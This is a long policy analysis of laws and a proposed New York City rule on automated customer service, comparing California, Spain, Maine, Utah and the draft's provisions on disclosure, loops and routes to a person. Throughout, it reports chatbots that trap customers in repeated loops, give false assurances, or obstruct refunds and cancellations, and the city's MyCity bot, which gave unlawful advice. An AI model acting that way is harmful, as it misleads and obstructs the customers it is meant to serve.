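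Businesses opposed the California bill. In April, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, objected on behalf of a coalition that the bill covered even free services and might apply to a Californian studying in New York. The bill also capped time on hold at five minutes at a time and ten minutes in total. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) argued that these limits were too rigid because the number of callers varies.

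A hypothetical call centre shows why this objection has some force. Its ten employees can each handle six calls an hour, or 60 in all, and in a normal hour 50 people call. One morning the company sends out a wrong bill, and 150 people call within an hour. The staff answer 60, leaving 90 waiting at the end of the hour, and the last of these will wait another hour and a half. To keep up, the company would have needed 25 employees, and on most days 15 of them would have had little to do.

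If the company is allowed to book appointments instead, the same ten people can call all 90 customers back over the next nine hours, because they have time for ten extra calls in each normal hour.

By late May, when the Assembly passed it, the bill required a good-faith effort within fifteen minutes, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur. In June CalChamber asked legislators to let callbacks and appointments count and to excuse outages and power shutoffs. The final text allows appointments and excuses outages and shutoffs. It does not cover free services, and identifies Californians by the address on their account. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September, promising "less time running in circles with customer service chatbots", according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026).

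### What California will require

The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, according to the statute as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). During regular business hours, these businesses must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where they offer customer service. A menu choice, a typed request or a commonly understood spoken command is enough. Under the statute, regular hours include ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week.

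Once the customer asks, the company must make a good-faith effort either to connect her to a person within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day for an employee to call or otherwise connect with her. Pharmacies have a third option, returning her call within one business hour. After an employee picks up, the company must try not to keep her waiting more than 15 minutes at a stretch or an hour in total.

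If Denise lived in California, her provider were large enough, and she typed "agent" at 12:10, the provider would have to try to reach her by 12:25 or offer her a later time, such as 11 o'clock the next morning. If an employee picked up after 14 minutes and then put her on hold three times for 14 minutes each, she would have waited 56 minutes and her lunch break would be over, but the provider would not have exceeded any limit.

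A company may never present a chatbot as a human, but it has to disclose that it is using one only if a reasonable person would probably mistake it for a human. The statute defines a chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language, so companies do not have to disclose a phone menu that works by keypress. An older California law barred companies from using bots disguised as humans to sell things, but it would not have helped Denise, who was disputing a charge.

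Several exceptions limit the law's reach:

- The 15 minutes do not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.
- A company that has no telephone service for customers on 1 January 2027 need not create one, provided customers can promptly reach a person some other way.
- Phone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's own service standards are exempt.
- Hospitals are exempt for communications about care, appointments, billing and insurance.
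- Consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile credit records, are exempt altogether.

Because of the last exemption, California's law would not have helped the customer in the CFPB's report whose refinancing stalled over a credit report.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and up to $10,000 for each one after that. The statute does not explain how to count violations. If a company unlawfully keeps 1,000 customers waiting and a court treats this as one initial violation, the company pays at most $5,000. If each customer counts as a separate violation, it could owe nearly $10 million. In the earlier example of two chatbots, a button for reaching an employee cost $1,750 a week in staff time, so a single $5,000 penalty would be cheaper than three weeks of compliance.

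The good-faith clause is a bigger obstacle for a prosecutor. A company meets it by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. Proof that customers waited 40 minutes would therefore not be enough. The prosecutor would have to show that the company's staffing and procedures were unreasonable, which would require the company's internal records. Companies can also cite unforeseen circumstances beyond their control, including some technical failures.

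California's law will give customers the right to ask for a human agent and require large companies to try to provide one. News coverage has made the law sound firmer than it is, much as it did New York's proposal. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) quotes a report that Californians will have "the right to speak to a real, live, actual" human agent.

The law may already be changing customer service software. PYMNTS reported in October that the software vendors Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handoff to a person into their AI products. Zendesk no longer charges its business clients for conversations that a human finishes. A vendor that is paid only when its software finishes the conversation has reason to improve it, but also some reason to delay the handoff.

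### Laws that require only honesty, and laws about decisions

Maine and Utah already require businesses to disclose their use of chatbots in some cases, according to *NYC Proposes Rule To End AI Chatbot Doom Loops* (Farrington, 2026). Neither state's disclosure law gives customers a way to reach a person.

Maine's 2025 law covers chatbots and other computer technology that businesses use to deal with consumers. If a reasonable consumer might think she is dealing with a human, the business must clearly tell her that she is not. This requirement would probably apply to a chat window named Max. Utah passed its law in 2024 and narrowed it a year later. An ordinary business there has to disclose its use of generative AI only if the customer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations, such as health care, must disclose it without being asked in some high-risk conversations. Denise never asked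 whether Max was human, so Utah's law would not have required her provider to tell her.

Other laws guarantee access to a human to review automated decisions. From January 2027, Colorado will let people ask for human review after an algorithm makes a consequential decision against them, and the reviewer must have the power to overturn it. European data protection law has given people a similar right since 2018. Elliott shows how little this helps in customer service with the case of Amy Pollick, whose PayPal account hackers had emptied. PayPal's automated assistant offered her a human four times, and she typed "Yes" each time, but no human came. Laws of this kind don't cover her case because nobody had made a decision about her for a human to review, and because they apply to matters such as credit, jobs, housing and health care, not the theft of $125.

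### Spain's three minutes

Spain has gone further than any American state. Its customer service law, Law 10/2025 of December 2025, applies to companies with at least 250 employees or more than €50 million in annual turnover. It also covers many smaller suppliers of basic services such as water, energy, transport and telecommunications. California's threshold of $500 million is roughly ten times as high, so a regional internet provider could be subject to the Spanish law but not the Californian one.

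Covered companies must answer 95% of customer service calls within three minutes. They may not use an answering machine or similar technology as the only means of contact, and a customer who starts with an automated system can ask for a person. Companies must generally resolve complaints within 15 working days. California's law sets no such deadline, so a company that connects Denise to an employee in ten minutes complies even if the employee never looks at her receipt.

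California's waiting limit applies to each customer's request but requires only a good-faith effort, while Spain's applies to a company's calls as a whole. Under Spain's limit, a company that receives 100,000 calls a month can leave 5,000 callers waiting longer and still meet the target. An inspector can check this from the phone system's logs without having to judge what was reasonable. But a company could put customers with expensive complaints in the slow 5%, and the overall figure would not reveal it.

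Spain gave companies twelve months to adapt, so most of these duties begin only days before California's. It is too early to know whether a strict limit leads companies to hire more staff or just to answer quickly and put the caller on hold.

### Is New York's rule the first of its kind?

Mamdani's administration announced its "first-in-the-nation" rule 22 days after Newsom signed AB 1609.

| Measure | Trigger | Time limit | Disclosure of the machine | Enforcer |
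|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal cable standards (as of 2024) | Customer phones a cable company | 30 seconds for 90% of calls | None | Local franchising authorities |
| Utah, 2024 | Customer asks whether she is dealing with AI | None | On request; sometimes unprompted in licensed occupations | State consumer protection agency |
| Maine, 2025 | Customer might mistake the machine for a person | None | Required | State attorney general |
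| Spain, 2025 | Customer calls or asks for a person | Three minutes for 95% of calls | Under separate EU law | Consumer authorities |
| California, from January 2027 | Customer asks a large business for a person | 15 minutes or an appointment within one business day, in good faith | If a reasonable person would probably be misled | Public prosecutors |
| New York City (proposed) | Business uses an automated customer service system | No fixed number of minutes; alternatives if the wait is unreasonably long | Always, at the start | DCWP |

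California has already enacted a law that requires businesses to disclose automated customer service and offer a route to a person, so New York City's proposal is not the first in the United States to do either. The city has a stronger claim to being first in addressing repeated, unhelpful answers. The state laws in the table all depend on whether customers know, or ask, what they are dealing with, or on how quickly they reach a person after asking for one. If a customer never asks for a person, California's 15-minute limit never starts, however many times the automated system gives the same useless answer. New York's draft would count such answers against the provider if they were repeated and unreasonable.

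Even this idea has a precedent in the CFPB's warning to banks about inaccurate answers. New York would extend the argument to irrelevant answers, apply it well beyond finance and write it into a binding rule. No earlier American measure described here does that, so "first of its kind" is fair if it refers to a general ban on doom loops. But the ban is still a draft, and unless DCWP adopts it within weeks, California's AB 1609 will take effect first, allowing customers there to ask for a person.

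## How New York's consumer agency came to write the rule, January to October 2026

Samuel Levine left the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in January 2025, when the Biden administration ended. The administration had not finished its campaign against time-wasting customer service. A year later he was running New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The agency issued or proposed rules on hotel fees, subscriptions and hidden charges before it turned to chatbots and phone menus in October 2026. The customer service proposal clearly borrows from those earlier rules, but what prompted it is harder to establish.

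### Levine and the executive orders

Levine began in the Illinois Attorney General's office, where he worked on the cost of higher education. He then advised Rohit Chopra, who was an FTC commissioner at the time and later headed the CFPB when it published its 2023 report on bank chatbots. Levine went on to run the FTC's consumer protection bureau under Lina Khan, who was known as chair for aggressive action against large companies. Khan co-chaired Mamdani's transition team, and Mamdani announced Levine's appointment on 22 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *NYC Dept. of Consumer and Worker Protection on the Vanguard* (2026). Levine's new agency licenses more than 45,000 businesses.

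On 5 January 2026, in his first week as mayor, Mamdani signed two executive orders. Executive Order 9 addressed junk fees, the mandatory charges that a business leaves out of its advertised price and adds later. It directed DCWP to consider new rules and legislation against them, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *NYC to Crack Down on Junk Fees and Subscription Tricks and Traps*. It also set up a task force under Levine and Julie Su, the deputy mayor for economic justice, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani Seeks to Eliminate Junk Fees* (2026). Executive Order 10 addressed subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel.

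An executive order instructs city agencies but cannot give them powers that the law does not. When a reporter at the signing asked whether the orders were more than symbolic, Mamdani replied that they directed DCWP to use all the authority it already had (NYC Mayor's Office transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Signs Executive Orders to Crack Down on Junk Fees*, 2026). The agency promised the same day to use its "full rulemaking authority" (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Statement from DCWP on Mayor Mamdani’s Executive Orders*, 2026). The promise mattered because DCWP cannot act against an unconscionable practice until it has written a rule on it.

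The orders covered fees and subscriptions, not customer service in general, but it came up at the signing. Letitia James, the state's attorney general, said that people had spent hours trying to cancel subscriptions, and had called her office after reaching customer service lines that were often AI or finding nobody to speak to. Mamdani said that New Yorkers without the time to fight a charge eventually pay the $3 or the $20. The effort of fighting a charge is a hassle cost, and his administration was already treating lost time as a harm that businesses inflict on consumers.

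The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) finished its first rule under Mamdani on 21 January. The rule bans hidden hotel fees and unexpected holds on guests' credit cards, according to the department's *Mamdani Administration Bans Hotel Hidden Fees and Unexpected Credit Card Holds* (2026). The public normally gets 30 days to comment on a draft, and Mamdani had been mayor for only 20 days, so the agency must have started work on the rule under Eric Adams.

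### Click to cancel

The subscription rule originated with the new administration and is the closest model for the customer service proposal. DCWP published the draft on 8 April, held a hearing on 8 May and announced the final version on 10 July. Businesses had to comply from 1 October.

The rule covers subscriptions that renew automatically or run until the customer cancels. Before asking for consent or card details, a business must state the price, how often it will charge, the deadline for avoiding the next charge and how to cancel. Customers must be able to cancel as easily as they signed up, and through the same medium. A gym that enrols members at its front desk must also let them cancel online. For most subscriptions of a year or more, the business must send a reminder 15 to 45 days before the deadline to cancel.

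One clause in the official text of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Click to Cancel Rule* is especially close to the later proposal on customer service. Under that clause, a business may not "obstruct or unreasonably delay" a request to cancel, for example by hanging up on callers, giving false information about how to cancel or misstating the reason for a delay. A business may still offer a departing customer a discount, as long as it does not use the offer to prevent the cancellation.

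The clause does not mention chatbots, but it seems to cover one that obstructs a cancellation. Suppose a gym charges a member $40 on the first of each month. She signed up on its website, and on 10 October she asks the site's chatbot to cancel her membership. It sends her a timetable of classes. She tries several more times, and the gym finally cancels in mid-January, after three more charges. The rule makes the gym liable for the $120 it charged her after her first attempt, and a first violation also carries a $525 fine.

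If she had instead asked the chatbot about a double charge in October and received the same timetable, the click-to-cancel rule would not have helped, because she would not have been trying to cancel. The October proposal would extend protection to complaints like this one.

DCWP had to explain why making cancellation difficult breaks a law that bans only deceptive and unconscionable practices. It argued that a business that sells a subscription without clearly offering an easy way to cancel deceives customers by leaving out an important fact about what they are buying. To argue that the practice is also unconscionable, the agency relied on two factors in the Consumer Protection Law. One is whether the terms make consumers risk more money than the immediate transaction involves. For example, someone who pays $15 for the first month but cannot cancel for a year ends up paying $180. The other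 is whether the business knows that consumers will be unable to get the benefits they expected.

The first of these factors doesn't fit a doom loop well. Denise's dispute is over $120 however long she spends with the chatbot, unless the delay leads to a late fee. The second fits better, since a provider that studies its own chat records may know that customers with billing disputes rarely get the help they were promised. DCWP therefore cannot simply copy its reasoning about subscriptions into a rule on customer service.

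State law also gave the agency more support on subscriptions. New York already had a statute on automatic renewals, and the city's subscription rule largely follows it, according to Inside Privacy's *New York City Adopts Click to Cancel Rule*. The city's rule differs mainly in setting higher fines and in requiring an online way to cancel for people who signed up in person, where the state would accept a telephone number. The state law caps the fine for a single violation at $100, or $500 if the violation was knowing. It also excuses honest mistakes by businesses that have reasonable procedures, a defence the city's rule does not expressly include.

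Companies in streaming, broadband, fitness, newspapers and other industries told DCWP that the state law was enough and that a local rule would cause confusion. The agency replied that its rule was consistent with the state's approach. Apart from minor changes to the clause on discount offers, the final text was much like the draft, according to National Law Review's *NYC Finalizes Click-to-Cancel and Hotel Junk Fees Rules* (2026). About 30 states have their own versions of click to cancel, according to Skadden's *New York City’s Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026).

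The FTC had also written a click-to-cancel rule while Levine ran its consumer protection bureau, so in New York he was returning to a policy he had already worked on. A federal appeals court struck down the FTC's rule in July 2025 on procedural grounds. According to Mondaq's *First Municipal Click to Cancel Rules on the Horizon*, an administrative law judge had found that the rule's economic effect would exceed $100 million a year, and the FTC had not done the preliminary analysis required for a rule of that size.

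DCWP had modest evidence that the rule was needed. It had received just over 100 complaints about cancelling subscriptions in 2025, in a city of 8.5 million, though most people who give up on cancelling probably never complain to a city agency. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive research group, estimated that the rule would save New Yorkers between $21.5 million and $162.5 million a year, or roughly $3 to $19 per resident. The city's announcement, NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Announces Landmark "Click-To-Cancel" Consumer Protection Rules* (2026), gave this range but put the savings at "hundreds of millions per year" at the top of the page, which is more than the institute's highest estimate. The institute also expected the rule to save at least 600,000 hours a year. Su called the hours people spend trying to cancel "stolen time" in the same announcement.

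The rule exempts, among others, banks, companies regulated by the state's Department of Financial Services, and businesses that operate under a local government franchise, as cable companies typically do. If Denise's internet provider is also the local cable company, she probably could not use the rule even to cancel her service. DCWP refused a broader exemption for all wireless and telecommunications companies, which had argued that federal law already protected their customers. The agency found that they had not identified any federal requirement to make cancelling easy.

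### Junk fees and the pace of rulemaking

The city announced a draft rule on junk fees on the same day as the final click-to-cancel rule. Businesses would have to include every mandatory charge except taxes in their advertised prices and keep records that justify each fee. If a company failed to hand over those records, the law would presume that DCWP's allegations were true, according to DLA Piper (2026). The rebuttable presumption in the customer service proposal also shifts some of the burden of proof from the agency to the company.

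| Rule | Draft published | Hearing | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click to cancel | 8 April | 8 May | Final on 10 July, in force since 1 October |
| Junk fees | 8 July | 7 August | Still a proposal |
| Automated customer service | 20 October | 19 November | Still a proposal |

The click-to-cancel rule went from a published draft to a final rule in about three months. DCWP had expected to deal with its junk fee draft between June and September, but WilmerHale still listed it as a proposal on 17 November, when the draft was more than four months old. The customer service rule may therefore take longer than click to cancel did, especially since it has no state statute to follow.

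### The city's own chatbot

While DCWP was starting work on subscriptions, City Hall was getting rid of the chatbot that had given business owners wrong legal advice. The Adams administration had launched the chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's cloud computing platform, in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's online services.

Besides the wrong answers about housing vouchers and cash, reporters found that the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. It also failed to state the minimum wage correctly, according to The Markup. A restaurant owner who followed its advice could have broken the law and cost the staff money. The errors were particularly damaging because the business owners using the chatbot were trying to comply with the law.

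Adams defended the chatbot and predicted that the city would have "the best chatbot system on the globe". Officials improved some answers and added a warning not to treat them as legal or professional advice. They also seem to have restricted the questions it would answer. This reduces errors, but users still need somewhere else to ask the questions it no longer answers.

Mamdani called the city's chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it cost around half a million dollars. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the cost of running it was unclear. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and was directing visitors to its main website.

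The mayor's stated reason for ending the chatbot was money. A member of his transition team had read the news reports and suggested it as a possible saving. Mamdani acknowledged that the half a million dollars saved would not close the city's $12 billion budget gap. His administration knew early on how badly a chatbot could fail, but that does not establish that anyone at DCWP started drafting the customer service rule because of it.

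### AI politics in the autumn

In July, *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (McDonough, 2026) reported that Mayor Mamdani personally avoided AI and faced calls both to expand the city's use of it and to restrain it. By the autumn he was emphasizing restraint more. On 2 September his administration announced a moratorium on generative AI in schools, which *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) called the broadest in the nation. On 14 September he said at City Hall that he found recent AI news "incredibly alarming", but according to *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad* (Edwards, 2026), he was not very specific about what the city could do. On 19 October, the evening before DCWP announced its proposal, he told an audience in Manhattan that the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

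The City Council was working on AI separately. Its speaker, Julie Menin, had once run DCWP and had stood beside Mamdani when he signed the January orders. In September she presented a package of AI bills and said the Council was not "looking to stifle innovation" (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*).

The Council's hearing on 5 October lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. The city billed it as the first of its kind in the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had agreed to send representatives, and several former employees of AI companies were due to testify about the technology's dangers. Levine was among the city officials expected to attend.

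Most of the ten bills dealt with risks very different from a billing dispute. Chen (2026) described the main bills in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. The lead bill would ban businesses from selling or using an AI system in the city unless a third party had validated it, and would require a human-operated "kill switch". Another would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines collected from AI companies. A third would let New Yorkers sue when weak safeguards allow people to jailbreak a system (trick it into ignoring its restrictions). City contractors would have to report AI safety incidents within 24 hours.

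None of these measures would help Denise. A chatbot could pass a safety test, have a kill switch and still send her instructions for returning a modem she no longer has. The bills are also limited to AI, unlike DCWP's proposal.

### What prompted the proposal

The city charter requires DCWP to publish an agenda of the rules it plans to write. The agenda for fiscal 2027 (July 2026 to June 2027) includes junk fees and click to cancel, as well as much smaller matters, such as the examination for sightseeing guides and the registration plates for pedicabs. It does not mention a rule on customer service, chatbots or phone menus.

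DCWP probably decided to write the customer service rule between the spring and October 2026. Its agenda seems to date from the spring, because it schedules click to cancel for April to May 2026. The agenda lists pedicab plates, so it would probably also have listed a rule affecting thousands of businesses if DCWP had already decided to write one. The agency may have been considering the idea earlier without being ready to announce it.

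The Council's hearing probably did not prompt the rule. DCWP published its draft only 15 days later, and the draft included a list of alternatives to a human transfer and drew on outside research, so the agency had probably done most of the work before the hearing. The hearing and the mayor's speeches had drawn attention to AI and may have influenced when and how the city announced the proposal, but no public document confirms this.

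DCWP's stated reasons are better documented. They were Levine's complaint about stalled refunds, which Sundaram reported, and outside research the agency cited. Protect Borrowers, which did some of that research, had been collecting complaints about Bilt's AI agents since at least March, so its work could have drawn DCWP's attention to the problem. But DCWP may have decided to act first and then looked for research to support its decision, and the citation alone cannot show which happened.

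## What the October text would require of a business

Chatbots Behaving Badly reports that DCWP justifies the rule by citing unresolved billing errors, unauthorized charges, refunds that customers can't obtain and accounts they can't get into. To prevent these harms, the rule would require a business that uses automated customer service to tell customers so at the start, give useful help in reasonable time, avoid trapping them in loops and offer a way to reach a person. Each of these duties is open to interpretation, and the duty to offer a person is weaker than most headlines suggest. DCWP may still change any of them before it adopts a final rule.

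### Disclosure at the start

A business would have to tell customers whenever they were dealing with an automated system, even if they were unlikely to mistake it for a person. Maine's law applies only when a customer might make that mistake, and Utah's generally requires disclosure only when the customer asks. New York's draft would cover even a phone menu that nobody could mistake for an employee. Ashurst Perkins Coie lists phone menus alongside AI chatbots as examples of covered systems.

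Most businesses could comply cheaply. They would need to add one recorded sentence to a phone menu, or a line of text above the first reply in a chat window. A notice in the website's terms of use would presumably not comply, because the business must tell customers clearly and at the start. The label "Max, your digital helper" might not be clear enough, since some customers would take Max for an employee who works online.

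Another difficulty is that a conversation can switch between a machine and an employee. If Denise's chat began with a machine, moved to an employee and then went back to the machine without warning, the opening notice would have been accurate, but by the end she would not know what she was talking to. A cautious business would repeat the notice at each switch.

A disclosure would have shown whether the three chat "agents" in one of the CFPB's complaints were machines. It would not have removed the $120 charge from Denise's bill, but it might have led her to ask for a person sooner and to doubt Max's promise that the charge would disappear.

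### Help in a "reasonable and timely manner"

Sundaram reports that automated systems would have to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner". The phrase comes with no fixed time limit, so what counts as timely would presumably depend on the problem. The credit card customer in the CFPB's report was trying to pay on the due date, so an answer the next morning would have come too late. Someone disputing last month's charge can usually wait a day without harm.

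A flexible standard suits a rule that covers businesses as different as pharmacies and gyms, but it makes it harder for a business to know whether it complies. Suppose a retailer's chatbot puts a customer through 25 minutes of security checks before it will discuss her order. Every question is relevant and none is repeated, so this is not a loop. DCWP could still argue that the help was not timely, and the retailer would reply that it was preventing fraud. Neither could be sure of winning until the agency issued guidance or a court decided a similar case.

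It is also unclear whether "help" means an answer or a remedy. An answer seems more likely, because the draft regulates how a business communicates. If Denise's provider looked at her receipt and wrongly rejected it within ten minutes, she would have received a prompt and relevant reply but would still have to dispute the charge some other way.

### The ban on doom loops

To prove a doom loop, DCWP would apparently have to show that the business promised customer service and then "repeatedly and unreasonably" either sent the customer to menus that did not address her problem or gave her unresponsive, irrelevant or erroneous information.

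Denise's chat contains all three types of bad answer. The list of topics she got when she asked for a person was unresponsive. The link for printing a shipping label was irrelevant, because she had already sent the modem back. Max's assurance that the charge would drop off her next bill was erroneous. The draft groups these together, but the erroneous answer may do the most damage, because the other two made it obvious that she had not received help.

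"Repeatedly" could mean that one customer received several useless answers, as Denise did, or that many customers received one each. If a chatbot gives 1,000 people the same wrong answer and each of them leaves at once, the business has repeated the error even though no customer received it twice. DCWP would be safer saying so in the final text if it wants the rule to cover that case.

The word "unreasonably" presumably protects a business whose system repeats itself for a good reason. A customer who asks five times for a refund on a coat sold as non-returnable may get the same correct refusal each time. A chatbot that asks a customer to rephrase an unclear question is doing what an employee would do, at least the first time or two.

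People could also dispute what counts as a promise of customer service. A "Help" button or a customer service number on a bill would probably count. A company might try to avoid the ban by labelling its chatbot "for information only", but it would still be running an automated system, so it would need to offer a route to a person.

DCWP proposes to call the doom loop unconscionable as well as deceptive. Part of its argument, as Chatbots Behaving Badly summarizes it, is that when someone buys a defective product and cannot get a refund, there is a gross disparity between what she paid and what she received. This argument fits Denise well, since the provider is charging her $120 for a modem it already has back, but it does not fit a customer who spends an hour trying to learn when a shop opens, because she has not overpaid. For that customer, DCWP would have to rely mainly on the broken promise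 of service.

### The route to a person

The draft does not order businesses to put a person on the line. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, it works in steps:

1. If a business runs an automated system and offers none of the specified routes to human help, DCWP presumes that it is breaking the rule.
2. The business can avoid the presumption by offering a single-step transfer, such as "Press 0", along with an estimated wait.
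3. When no representative is free, or the queue would take unreasonably long, the business may give the customer another option.

It can choose among seven alternatives:

- the hours when human representatives are available
- a phone number
- a live chat
- a contact form
- a number for text messages
- an email address
- a way to leave a message and request a callback, with a stated time for the reply

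Some of these would do little for the customer. A customer who gets a notice of opening hours learns only when to try again. A phone number may lead to the same menu she just left. The list also includes an email address, so a company in Bilt's position could argue that its long queue entitled it to send Christina, the Boston law student, to email, as Bilt's bot did. DCWP's best reply would be that the automated email she then received was an unresponsive answer, and so part of a loop.

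The callback is more useful because the business has to commit to a time. In an anonymous public comment on the proposal, one New Yorker described yelling at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave information the staff needed to fill a prescription. The commenter asked only for voicemail, not a direct line to a person. The draft would allow the pharmacy to offer voicemail, but when its staff were busy it could also choose to offer an email address.

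The estimated wait helps people decide whether to join the queue. If six callers are ahead of Denise, and two employees each take ten minutes per call, she will wait at least half an hour. If she knows this and has only 20 minutes of her lunch break left, she could hang up and try another day.

A business may switch to an alternative when the wait is "unreasonably long", but it is unclear whether half an hour qualifies. The exception could also reward understaffing, because a company with fewer employees has longer queues and so may be free to offer an email address more often. DCWP could respond that a queue that is too long every afternoon is the company's own choice, but that view would be easier to enforce if the final text included it.

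"Single step" has a similar weakness. A phone menu might mention the 0 key only after four levels of options, and the caller would need only one step from there. Unless the final rule requires businesses to announce the option early, a business could comply with the wording while keeping most callers from finding the option.

### Overturning the presumption

The presumption would let DCWP start by showing that a business runs an automated system and offers none of the listed routes, which an inspector can check in a few minutes. The business would then have to produce evidence in its defence. Without the presumption, DCWP would have to show from transcripts or complaints that customers had been sent through the same steps repeatedly.

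City rules already use presumptions in this way. If a shop displays a sign refusing cash, the rules presume that it is violating the city's requirement to accept cash. Such a sign is close to an admission. The lack of a "Press 0" option is weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because a system without one may still serve most people well, so a business would have more grounds to contest the presumption.

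The best evidence would probably show that customers got what they needed. A parking company whose software had correctly settled 990 of its last 1,000 disputes could argue that hardly anyone needed a person, although the other ten customers would still have had no one to turn to. A shop might show that customers can easily talk to staff at the counter, an option that is not among the seven alternatives. Another business might prove that a fault had disabled its transfer key for an afternoon. A high containment rate should not count for much, since it includes everyone who gave up. How much proof a business would need is uncertain and may remain so until DCWP brings a case.

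Giving customers a way to reach a person would remove the presumption, but probably would not protect a business from every claim. DCWP could presumably still use the transcripts to prove that a customer had received six useless answers before noticing the option to say "agent". Otherwise, a business could avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told people by adding a button for reaching an employee.

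### Three invented businesses

**A furniture chain with a "Press 0" option.** The chain answers its phone with an AI agent, which introduces itself as automated and tells callers they can press 0 to reach a person. A customer whose table arrived with a broken leg presses 0, hears that the wait is 12 minutes, and speaks to an employee after 20. The chain has probably complied, since an honest estimate can be wrong. If the chain quoted 12 minutes every day while callers waited an hour, the estimate might be deceptive. If pressing 0 only replayed the main menu, the chain would have no transfer and would face the presumption unless it offered another route to a person.

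A bicycle shop run by two mechanics might have a website with a chatbot that answers questions about prices and repairs, and a callback request form as the only way to reach the mechanics. The form seems to be enough at midnight, when nobody is available. At three in the afternoon, however, one mechanic may be free. Since the text allows alternatives to a direct transfer only when nobody is available or the line is too long, a strict reading would require the shop to offer a transfer then. The owner could fairly argue that a mechanic who is busy with a repair is not available either.

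The list includes contact forms and states no deadline for them, but a callback request needs a stated time for the reply. A form that requests a callback could count as either. The shop could avoid the ambiguity by promising to call back by the end of the next working day and keeping a record that it did. Adding its phone number to the page would take five minutes and might help more customers.

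Suppose a clothing store accepts returns for 30 days, but its chatbot tells a customer who bought an $80 coat 20 days ago that the limit is 14 days. She asks again, gets the same answer and keeps the coat. The chat window has a button for reaching an employee, but it doesn't protect her because she believes she already has her answer and so doesn't press it.

Both answers were erroneous, but it is unclear whether two erroneous answers count as "repeatedly". Whether the store acted unreasonably might depend on what it knew. If an employee had noticed the error a month earlier and not corrected it, DCWP would have a strong case. The case would be much weaker if the chatbot had first made the mistake that morning and the store had corrected it by evening.

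DCWP might not need the new rule for this case, because the Consumer Protection Law already bans deceptive statements. The agency has sued CarGurus, a car-shopping website, alleging a misleading AI chatbot, junk fees and false advertising, according to a city announcement carried in Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). In September, DCWP and two other city agencies also warned that a business remains responsible for deceptive statements its chatbot makes. The October draft would write that principle into the city's rules. The doom-loop ban would therefore add most when an answer is useless but not false, such as when a chatbot keeps sending Denise instructions for returning a modem.

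### "A right to a human"

News reports tend to overstate what the draft would require. Gold writes that businesses would connect people to an employee "quickly", but the provisions on reaching a person set no maximum for either the estimated wait or the stated callback time. A business could accurately announce a 50-minute wait and then offer an email address because the wait is so long. Sundaram writes that customers would have the option of talking with a person, but that would be true only when an employee is free. Davy's description, "a simple way to reach a human representative", is closer to the text, since an email may eventually reach one.

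The city announced in late October that the rule "will put an end to" doom loops, according to Newsroom America. But DCWP had not yet adopted the rule, and a ban on repeated and unreasonable loops would leave some loops lawful. The agency's press release, which Chatbots Behaving Badly cites, and the headline from Protect Borrowers both present the proposal as a measure against AI. A company that relied on those descriptions might wrongly conclude that the rule would not cover its old phone menu.

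DCWP's draft would not give customers a right to insist on a person. A furniture shop whose staff were all busy at noon could give out an email address without promising a reply by any particular day. New York State already imposes a duty closer to such a right on cable television companies. Under *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 16 § 890.90*, as it stood in October 2024, they must have trained representatives available to callers during normal business hours. A machine may answer at night, but a representative must respond on the next business day.

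Some descriptions of California's 15-minute limit are similarly simplified. *Customer Service Wait Times* (Lee, 2026) introduces the law as requiring large companies to connect customers to live agents within 15 minutes, but an appointment also satisfies it.

### A representative who cannot fix the problem

Suppose Denise calls again, presses 0 and reaches an employee after ten minutes. He can see that the modem was returned, but only the returns department can remove the charge, and he can't transfer her there. Chatbots Behaving Badly raises this possibility and calls it a dead end staffed by the company.

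The provider would probably have met the requirement to offer a route to a person, because Denise took a single step, waited in line and spoke to a human representative. As Sundaram describes it, the duty to give timely help applies to automated systems, so it would not cover her conversation with an employee. DCWP could argue that a company deceives customers if it promises service and then staffs its phones with people who cannot provide any. But it can already make that argument under the general ban on deception, and the draft adds little to it.

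Companies have good reasons to limit what employees can do. A new employee who could approve any refund might make expensive mistakes or favor a friend. A more reasonable rule would require that a representative be able to either solve the problem or pass it to someone who can, and the employee who answered Denise could do neither.

In the earlier example of 500 customers asking for money, the company paid only $7,500 when its chatbot could offer no more than a $15 credit and a manager was very hard to reach. Suppose a "Press 0" option lowers the hassle of reaching a manager from the equivalent of $110 to $40, but the employee who answers first can still offer only $15. The 100 customers with serious claims now persist and get $120 each, which raises the company's payments to $18,000. The 300 customers with $40 claims still settle for $15, so together they get $7,500 less than their claims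 are worth. They would get the full amount only if the first employee could check and pay their claims.

DCWP might have trouble detecting this from a company's records. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, the logs the draft would require distinguish customers who reached a person from those who joined a queue or received an alternative, but do not show whether anyone corrected the charge. The agency could partly address this in the final text by requiring human representatives to have the authority to resolve a complaint or a way to transfer it to someone who does.

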